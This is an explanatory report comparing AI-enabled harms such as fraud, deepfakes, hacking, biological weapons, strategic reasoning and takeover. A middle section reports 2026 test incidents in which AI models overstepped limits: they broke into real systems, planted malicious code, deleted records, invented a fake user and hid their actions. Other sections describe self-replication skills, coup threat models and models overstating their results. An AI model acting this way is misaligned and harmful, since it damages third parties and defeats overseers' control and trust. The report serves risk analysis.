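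Some victims suffer more than financial harm. According to PPC Land, the FBI received more than 75,000 complaints of *sextortion*, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, and passed on more than 5,700 that involved minors. The FBI counts these complaints separately from AI cases, so the number involving fake images is unknown. But with AI, a blackmailer no longer needs the victim to have sent a real picture.

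Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, certainly involve AI. In February 2026 the UN children's agency, UNICEF, reported survey results suggesting that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims in the past year, including about one child in 25 in some of those countries. Schoolmates can make such images with a phone app, so this harm requires neither criminal skill nor a very capable AI system.

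Chatbots can also harm vulnerable users without anyone intending it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. The figure measures how many people in distress talk to the chatbot, not how many it harms, and some of them may have got useful help. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a relative's suicide. Safeguards against hacking and bioterrorism would not protect these users.

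### Who comes first, and what the order is good for

| Harm | People affected | What they lose | Is AI involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches in Japan, April to mid-October 2026 | About 260 million, with many repeats | Privacy | Suspected in many cases |
| Sexual deepfakes of children in 11 countries, one year | At least 1.2 million | Privacy, dignity, safety | Yes |
| Internet crime reported to the FBI, 2025 | About 1 million complaints | Mostly money | In 22,364 complaints, by the victims' account |
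| Forced labour in scam centres, Myanmar and Cambodia | Perhaps 220,000 | Freedom, often physical safety | Unclear |
| AI-assisted biological attacks | None on record | | |

Hacking ranks first if everyone affected counts equally, because one breach can expose millions. But most of those people will never notice any effect, and they are harmed less than a child in a deepfake or a captive in a scam centre. If severity counts too, deception probably ranks first, even allowing for the patients who have died after attacks on hospitals. Biology ranks last by either measure, because the scientists Anthropic caught using Claude for worrying research haven't, as far as anyone knows, hurt anybody.

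This ranking is useful to people who will handle next year's cases. A police force can use it to decide how many fraud investigators to hire, and a consumer protection agency can see that older people need warnings about investment scams more than about computer worms. Banks can delay large transfers to new accounts, and insurers can price ransomware policies based on the number of recent claims.

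The same insurer wouldn't price hurricane cover from last year's claims, because most years have no great hurricane. Biology is an extreme case of this problem. Even at the 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that Righetti estimates for AI without safeguards, a ranking by recorded victims would probably put biology last every year for a decade. Ranking health threats by their victims in 2018 would have put new coronaviruses near the bottom, but COVID-19 killed millions of people within two years of appearing.

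### Does attention to catastrophe neglect people hurt now?

Some critics think studying AI catastrophes does harm by drawing attention away from existing victims. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI researchers made this argument in 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to deal with worker exploitation, the spread of fake media and the concentration of power in a few companies, instead of hypothetical future minds. The critics have better evidence in one respect, because existing fraud victims can describe what happened to them, while the estimate for epidemics depends on inputs that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

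People who work on catastrophic risk reply that the uncertainty is unavoidable, because waiting for victims means waiting until prevention has failed. Unlike bank customers whose deposits are stolen, people who die cannot be compensated. They can also point out that present harms already receive funding. Businesses spend about $100 billion a year on preventing cybercrime because they pay for much of the damage themselves, but no company would bear more than a tiny part of the cost of a pandemic.

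In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms, using survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. The experiments measured what ordinary people worry about after reading a headline. They can't show how governments divide their budgets or safety teams divide their time, where devoting more to one problem leaves less for others.

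Lukosiute and colleagues note that large companies and rich countries account for most of the $100 billion in spending, while small businesses, hospitals and poorer countries may get little benefit from AI-powered defences. The spending does even less to protect a pensioner who willingly sends money to a scammer posing as a friend.

The critics' complaint applies best to AI companies' own safety rules. Lukosiute and colleagues observe that these rules typically focus on single events that do enormous damage, and they think this may miss smaller harms that add up. If AI raised the losses from every kind of online crime by 2%, the world would lose another $10 billion a year, yet no single incident would be large enough to trigger the rules. A company could also monitor these cumulative losses without relaxing its precautions against biological weapons.

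## Where does strategic reasoning rank, and does the order change when AI acts on its own?

Strategic reasoning is harder to rank than hacking or biology, partly because it combines several skills: forecasting events, planning far ahead, persuading people, and political manoeuvring (building alliances and outplaying rivals). AI systems are better at some of these than others. They roughly match the best people at some kinds of forecasting and are more persuasive than ordinary people in experiments, but they are largely untested in real politics.

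### Forecasting

The best evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which people and AI systems give probabilities for future events. Each forecast gets a Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

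AI is quickly catching up with the best human forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models seemed to beat the website's crowd but did much worse than superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters still led ForecastBench in early 2026 by 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to take the lead by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

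By July several AI systems had matched superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results for two kinds of question. A computer generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. On an early leaderboard for these, 17 AI systems now rank above superforecasters. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the median superforecaster on those.

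The institute calls this parity rather than superiority because the margins of error overlap. Its superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison also depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time.

Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters can see the current market price. Good Judgment, a company that sells human superforecasters' predictions, points out in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August and found that none reliably beat the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their parity may therefore mean only that both end up near the market price.

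The best AI systems can fairly be called superhuman at forecasting questions that require looking up a lot of data. On one-off events, which matter more to a strategist, the evidence suggests that only specially built systems are about as good as the best people. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from Astral Codex Ten, reports that ordinary chatbots were still far behind professional forecasters on Metaculus in May 2026.

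### Planning, persuasion and war games

Evidence on long-range planning comes mostly from software tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI abilities, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as AISI does for hacking, but requires them to succeed only half the time. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

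But a software task rarely has an opponent who reacts to what the programmer does, as a rival politician would. Even Zero Energy, the simulated company network that the Astra models took over, had nobody defending it.

Researchers have tested persuasion more directly. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take an online quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding tried to talk them into a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers went along with the AI about 68% of the time and with the humans about 60%. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, not professionals such as barristers or campaign managers, so the result doesn't show that the model is superhuman.

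Political opinions are harder to shift than quiz answers. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans chatted with an AI model before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The shift was small, but several times what researchers have measured for television-style campaign adverts. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

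In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain to find out what makes a model persuasive. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling it which technique to use increased it by up to 27%. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

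In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part and paid attention. A real campaign first has to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and its opponents can use one too.

The evidence is weakest for political manoeuvre. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances, and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game, which is very good but not superhuman. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models bluffed and tried to read each other's intentions, but in 95% of the games at least one of them used a tactical nuclear weapon, and none surrendered in any game.

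Payne's games had no human players, so they show how the models behaved but not whether the models would beat a general or a diplomat. An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive. Because the crisis was fictional, there is no real outcome for judging who was right.

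### The case for ranking strategic reasoning first

The idea that a few abilities could give an AI system an overwhelming advantage goes back to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six of them.

| Bostrom's ability | What it could provide |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A smarter AI, which could then acquire the other abilities |
| Strategizing | Plans for distant goals that succeed against intelligent opponents |
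| Social manipulation | Human helpers, and influence over governments |
| Hacking | Stolen computing power and money, and control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Wealth to buy influence, services and equipment |

Strategic reasoning covers two of the six abilities on Bostrom's list. Biology isn't listed separately because he treated it as one of several technologies that an AI might research.

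People who rank strategic reasoning first argue that it makes every other ability more dangerous. A good strategist could increase all four quantities in SaferAI's risk formula, for instance by recruiting more attackers or choosing a moment when a hospital is least prepared. If AI raised each quantity by 20%, the total risk would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1).

AI's strategic reasoning could also help a small group seize power. Amodei writes that this worries him "likely substantially more" than individuals using AI to cause destruction. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and censors, who sometimes refuse to obey. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. Amodei fears that AI could do the work of such people, so that a handful of leaders wouldn't need anyone else's consent.

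He describes four tools that such leaders might use: swarms of armed drones, surveillance of everyone's conversations, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and a "virtual Bismarck" that advises on diplomacy and war. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, presumably including his own.

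Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror with very capable AI, which might find hidden submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. A government could also use surveillance and propaganda to take control so gradually that there was never a clear moment to retaliate. He thinks countermeasures would work only for countries with AI about as powerful as the attacker's. Whoever has the most powerful AI could use it to build the next generation and pull further ahead.

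A regime that AI helped to install could kill an enormous number of people. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions. For a regime that killed 10 million, AI would have to raise the yearly chance of it taking power by 0.12 percentage points, or about 1 in 800, to match the 12,000 deaths a year that AI adds in Righetti's epidemic model. Rulers usually want people to rule, so this route is unlikely to end in extinction, though Grey and Segerie would still call a permanent dictatorship existential.

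Amodei's argument supports worrying about seizures of power more than it supports ranking strategic reasoning first. Only two of his four tools are strategy or persuasion, and the other two, drones and mass surveillance, would need engineering and hacking. He also assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, available in millions of copies, and more or less controlled by one side. In late 2026, however, several companies in two countries have models of similar strength.

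### The case against

A plan harms nobody until someone carries it out. If a strategist has no virus, exploit or army to use, the multiplication above becomes 2.1 times zero, which is zero. On this view, strategy belongs in the risk models for hacking and biology, as a factor that increases the other quantities, and shouldn't be ranked separately.

That objection is stronger against planning than against persuasion. Dictators rarely kill anyone themselves, and their power consists largely of other people obeying them. An AI system that could win that kind of obedience could act through people in the same way. Persuasion already harms people through fraud, without any other advanced ability.

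A second objection is that AI may not have much room to improve on the best humans. Some events, for example, may be so close to random that nobody can forecast them well. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't expect AI to be unimportant, and one heading in their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reads "normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable." ForecastBench results fit their prediction about forecasting so far, since AI has caught up with superforecasters on one-off events without clearly passing them.

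If the prediction holds, superhuman strategy would be a smaller advantage than superhuman hacking. An attacker with a new exploit can enter systems that nobody else can, while a forecaster who estimates 63% when the market price implies 60% gains little. Strategic skill may still give an advantage when AI applies it quickly and in many places at once. A government that could assign a competent AI adviser to every official and a patient AI persuader to every voter might not need any of them to be exceptionally skilled.

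A more serious problem is that strategic reasoning is hard to measure. A tester can check whether a model broke into a network, but can't compare a coup attempted with AI to the same coup attempted without it. Chess, quizzes and war games are poor substitutes because they leave out most of what makes politics hard, including people who change sides.

As a result, there is no accepted risk model for strategic reasoning, nothing like GovAI's estimates for worms and epidemics. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar at the research organisation Forethought, comes closest. It describes how leaders might rely on AI workers loyal only to them, or build secret loyalties into AI systems that others trust. This is a useful account of how a seizure of power could happen, but it doesn't yield an estimate of expected deaths.

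Someone could probably build such a model. Political scientists have counted nearly 500 attempted coups since 1950, about half of them successful, which is much better data than anyone has on engineered epidemics. But most of these coups happened in poor countries with weak institutions, so they are of little help in predicting what a president with an AI-run army, or the head of an AI company, might manage.

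Until someone does this work, we can't rank strategic reasoning precisely. The published evidence is consistent with it ranking above biology or well below hacking.

### Why hacking matters more to a misaligned AI

All of this assumes that people are in charge. A misaligned AI pursuing its own aims would start with different strengths. An AI system in a data centre might have plenty of the skill that a typical terrorist lacks, but be unable to do the physical work that a terrorist can.

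Hacking is the one dangerous ability that an AI acting on its own could use immediately and entirely through software. It could break into accounts to get money and into data centres to get computers, then run copies of itself on those computers. The copies would make it harder to switch off and let it do more work at once. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which tests the smaller skills this would take, such as buying computing power and copying a model's files. The best models at the time could do many of the separate tasks, but AISI didn't think they could yet combine them.

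A leading AI model could not copy itself as easily as a worm can. The WannaCry worm could run on an old office computer, but the strongest AI models need racks of specialised chips. Most of the machines a worm infects would be useless to such a model, and the owner of a large cluster is likely to notice a sudden jump in its use. A smaller or less capable copy could run on many more machines.

Biology would probably come later, because an AI would need people or robots to handle the materials. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, told Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that physical embodiment becomes the main bottleneck once AI outperforms people inside data centres. A pandemic would also be reckless for an AI that still depends on human electricians, which is why one of RAND's four requirements for extinction is that the AI can keep working without human help.

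Money and persuasion could shorten the wait. Amodei notes that people already do plenty of work for people they have never met, so an AI might hire humans to act for it. It could also look for allies. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a warning from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, that an AI resisting a government could play groups with conflicting goals against each other. Ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing an AI out of control or a government abusing one. Strategic reasoning would therefore rise in the ranking along with hacking.

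### What AI models did during tests in 2026

Some of these first steps have already happened, though not as part of any bid for power. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. In each case, testers had asked the model to find hidden information on a fictional network and told it that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet connected. The models ran without their usual hacking safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

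Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It set out to plant malicious code in PyPI, the public library that most Python programmers install software from. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. When this failed, it found a free email service and uploaded the code. Fifteen systems installed the code, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

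In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points. In January an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

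Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures, but its later assessment attributes them to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the record to make this less plausible, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous.

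Anthropic also found that the misbehaving models worked alone, pursued nothing beyond the task and did not try to hide what they had done. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but METR has agreed to investigate independently.

The finding about concealment doesn't cover a separate case that AISI reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano described how the model treated a maintainer of public software who was in its way. The model invented another user to argue that its malicious code was reasonable, broke into the maintainer's email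 and tried to hide what it had done.

Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real systems. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. In July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a hacking test, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the break-in, discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

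These incidents are good evidence that hacking comes first when a model acts on its own. Mythos 5 looked for money and accounts without anyone suggesting it, and in the AISI case it combined hacking with persuasion. The incidents are much weaker evidence about what a model would do with power, since every model was trying to finish an exercise people had given it. But a model that will take whatever it finds useful for its task can do damage even if it doesn't seek power for its own sake.

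### Christiano's warning and a sceptic's answer

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant a world in which AI systems pursue their own goals and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. He thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die.

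Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was nearer to 10% than 1%, and higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year at the current pace. Part of his reasoning is that training rewards a model for getting high scores, which isn't the same as having the goals people have. He wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying "I think they should stop that right now". Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he was criticising an industry that he helps to oversee.

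If he is even roughly right, a takeover outranks everything else in expected deaths. If it killed a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, a 10% chance would mean 80 million expected deaths for the year. Even if the chance were a thousand times lower, there would be 80,000 expected deaths, several times as many as in Righetti's model of epidemics with AI help. To rank takeover below those epidemics, a sceptic has to believe that the chance is lower than about 1 in 60,000, or that a takeover would kill far fewer than 800 million people.

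Many people reject such calculations. Like Hinton, the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any such figure a wild guess, and he thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one, according to Axios. Christiano's estimate doesn't come from a risk model that others can check line by line, so multiplying it by 800 million produces another guess.

Williams gives a more careful sceptical answer. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and doesn't think human abilities have any ingredient that machines can't copy, but he doubts the speed and scale of the change that people who expect superintelligence predict. They expect the fastest transformation in human history within a few years, and he argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He suspects that AI will take longer to improve itself than they think, that its abilities will stay uneven, and that society will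 change more gradually.

But Williams concedes that he knows of no conclusive argument for this view, and that even the best arguments leave the warnings broadly right. Past forecasts don't support the sceptics either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July of that year. Fast progress doesn't settle whether an AI would try to take over, however.

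Slower progress would also change the ranking. With ten years instead of one, governments could test models more thoroughly and developers could learn from incidents like those of 2026. In the meantime, most of the danger would come from people misusing AI, and the comparison between epidemics and cyberattacks would matter more.

### AI that does AI research

The disagreement about speed is largely about automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that his main short-term worry is AI doing more and more of the work of building AI. Like strategic reasoning, this ability doesn't harm anyone directly. Bostrom put its equivalent first on his list because it could lead to all the other abilities.

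There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR studied research at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, and found nothing that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year.

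The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

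In October, Epoch AI, a research group, tested a harder skill, the ability to invent something new. It gave models a problem that human researchers had recently solved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the solution but could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Epoch then compared their best method with the human one.

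GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method did, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that AI can invent such a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" because the models' write-ups overstated their results. The test covered only one problem, and AI might do better on others.

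Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw something similar in August when it had models without internet access look for faster ways to train a small language model. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest, but no model produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ideas all resembled published ones.

These results don't contradict METR's. A research team can work much faster when AI writes the code, runs the experiments and tunes the details, even if people still supply the new ideas. The speed-up would then be limited by how quickly people come up with good ideas. If AI learns to supply those too, that limit disappears, so a low score on Epoch's test is reassuring only while it stays low.

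Faster AI research would probably bring the biology danger forward more than the hacking danger. The hacking advance in GovAI's worm model may already be here, so faster research could do little to hasten it. The biology advance looks further off. If it was eight years away at the old pace, a lasting doubling of that pace would bring it within four years, or somewhat longer if people still need time in the laboratory. That would shorten the period in which hacking is the more urgent worry and leave governments as little as half the time to prepare for an epidemic.

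## How do experts, AI companies and laws rank these abilities?

Experts, AI companies and lawmakers put hacking and biology at or near the top of their lists of AI dangers, but few rank one above the other. One large survey of experts puts the two in a single category. Company policies and laws set thresholds for serious harm that differ greatly in how they weigh deaths against money.

### A survey of 272 experts

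For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

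Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad each risk could become over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm that is hard to count, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new precautions against AI risks, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

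| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions (95% range) | With practical precautions | Experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (17–26%) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15–28%) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12–25%) | 11% | 23.5% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With precautions, only five did, but all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The estimate for misaligned AI fell from about 17% to 9%.

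The last column comes from a separate question, in which respondents could choose up to three of the 24 risks. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of respondents. The weapons and cyberattacks risk was chosen about twice as often as that, but nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose it.

These results can't show whether hacking is worse than biology, because the study groups them together. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to cause harm, such as by writing malicious software, developing a biological weapon or building armed drones. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from the abilities themselves, including through accidents and misaligned AI. Its definition lists persuasion and political strategy alongside hacking and weapons development, so the study can't rank strategic reasoning separately either. The 95% ranges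 for the top three risks also overlap so much that their order could easily be due to chance.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no proven record as forecasters. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who worry about AI may also have been keener to take part, and asking experts only about their own field may have raised the estimates further. The survey didn't specify the precautions, so experts may have imagined different ones. The probabilities can't simply be added together, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

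Saeri and colleagues report that the results broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This only weakly supports a figure of 21%, since an estimate of about 2% would also fall within that range. Forecasting tournaments that required 800 million deaths for a catastrophe produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

### How much of the 21% is hacking?

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* described the main result as a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions. This is misleading because a computer worm that caused more than $100 billion in damage but killed nobody would also count as a catastrophe.

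Righetti's epidemic model gives a rough check on how much of the 21% comes from biology. He puts the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic, with AI help and no safeguards, at about 1% a year, or 5% over five years. His definition of an epidemic requires only 10,000 deaths, so the chance of one that kills a million is lower. If the experts agreed with him, most of their 21% would have to come from hacking, other weapons, attacks by governments or harms that are hard to count. They may instead have been more worried about biology than he is, and it isn't possible to tell which from the published figures.

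The severity scale also doesn't require the damage to come from a single event. Cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, or $2.5 trillion over five years, so AI would have to increase it by only 4% to add $100 billion. Fraud has its own category in the study, so only part of that increase would count under weapons and cyberattacks. Still, an expert who added up five years of ordinary cyberattacks could have given a high probability of catastrophe without expecting any single disaster.

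### What do AI and bank leaders fear most?

AI leaders are more definite. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that almost all of them privately name the same greatest fear, a deadly pathogen that spreads too quietly, widely and quickly for anyone to stop. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta, signed an open letter that June warning of biological weapons made with AI's help and calling for more safeguards.

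Amodei has also argued publicly for ranking biology first, but the private answers are harder to assess because Axios doesn't say who or how many people gave them. People asked about their greatest fear may also think of the worst plausible event, and Axios describes the pathogen scenario as plausible, not likely. The leaders' answers therefore fit a ranking by possible mass casualties better than one by harm in a typical year.

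Some of these leaders also have a commercial interest in the subject. Axios notes that critics of open-weight models often use the pathogen argument, and limits on such models would help companies that sell access to closed ones. The fear may still be sincere, and Righetti's model gives a reason to take it seriously. Axios supports the argument with the Delphi study's 12% estimates, but those estimates also cover hacking.

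Bankers, by contrast, worry most about hacking. "Cyber is our biggest risk," Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of the American bank JPMorgan, said in May 2026 during a joint appearance with Amodei, adding that it had been for years (Lichtenberg 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). He said that companies used to have a week or two to install a patch but now needed to do it within minutes. Weeks before Dimon spoke, the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had called Wall Street's chief executives to an emergency meeting about Claude Mythos.

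Amodei called the hacking risks "very real" too. He guessed that other American AI companies were one to three months behind Anthropic and Chinese ones perhaps six to twelve months behind, which gave defenders roughly that long to fix the flaws Mythos had found. He thought software could end up safer than before if everyone responded well.

Dimon and the AI leaders can all be right, because Dimon was talking about the risk to a bank. Criminals try to break into banks every day, and a bank could lose its customers' money and trust in a successful attack. A pandemic would hurt a bank too, but most of the people it killed would have no connection to that bank. The experts in the Delphi study also rated finance among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, along with information and national security.

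A third answer is war. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, compares ways that people's use of very powerful AI could lead to extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. It excludes takeovers by misaligned AI. Martin calls war the biggest threat because it has often made new technologies destructive and AI could plausibly make wars more likely and more deadly. For example, an automated warning system might misread an attack, or each side might fear that the other was about to gain a decisive lead in AI.

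He also compares eight kinds of weapon that AI could improve. He classes only biological weapons and cyberattacks as near-term, because AI could help with much of the work through software alone and make both available to more people. He ranks autonomous drones and automated military command later, and more advanced nuclear weapons later still. He rates a permanent worldwide dictatorship as less plausible than war.

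Martin scores the scenarios from 1 to 10 for likelihood and severity, but he says the scores reflect his first intuitions, not rigorous evidence. The report also draws on a 2019 survey whose respondents had a median confidence of 2 out of 7 in their own estimates. His ranking is most useful as a reminder that governments could use hacking, biology and strategic reasoning together, a risk that comparing only criminals and lone attackers leaves out.

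### Which abilities do AI companies track?

AI companies' safety policies carry more weight than their leaders' remarks because the policies can delay a product. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the closest tracking for three abilities: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research that improves AI itself. An ability must meet five criteria to join this list. OpenAI must be able to describe a plausible route from the ability to harm and measure progress along it. The harm must be severe, beyond what people could have done with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

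Each tracked ability has two thresholds:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or creates a threat with no human involved |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on them |
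| AI research | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would | Automates AI research fully, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model rated High in biology or hacking needs strong safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model rated Critical in any of the three needs safeguards even during development, and the policy calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones. The strictest response is therefore the same for all three, and the policy doesn't rank them, though it mentions "millions of deaths" only for biology. For hacking, it describes a catastrophe caused by breaking into military or industrial systems, without estimating a death toll.

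Hacking was the first of these abilities to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra met the threshold for hacking but scored below the provisional marks on all four of OpenAI's current tests for Critical biology. For example, it scored 0.40 at predicting how small changes would affect a human protein, below the mark of 0.60. Astra's results were mixed on tests for the lower biology threshold. It answered 56% of SecureBio's virology questions correctly, above the 31% that OpenAI uses as a mark for strong experts, but scored 41% at correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, below the expert mark of 54%.

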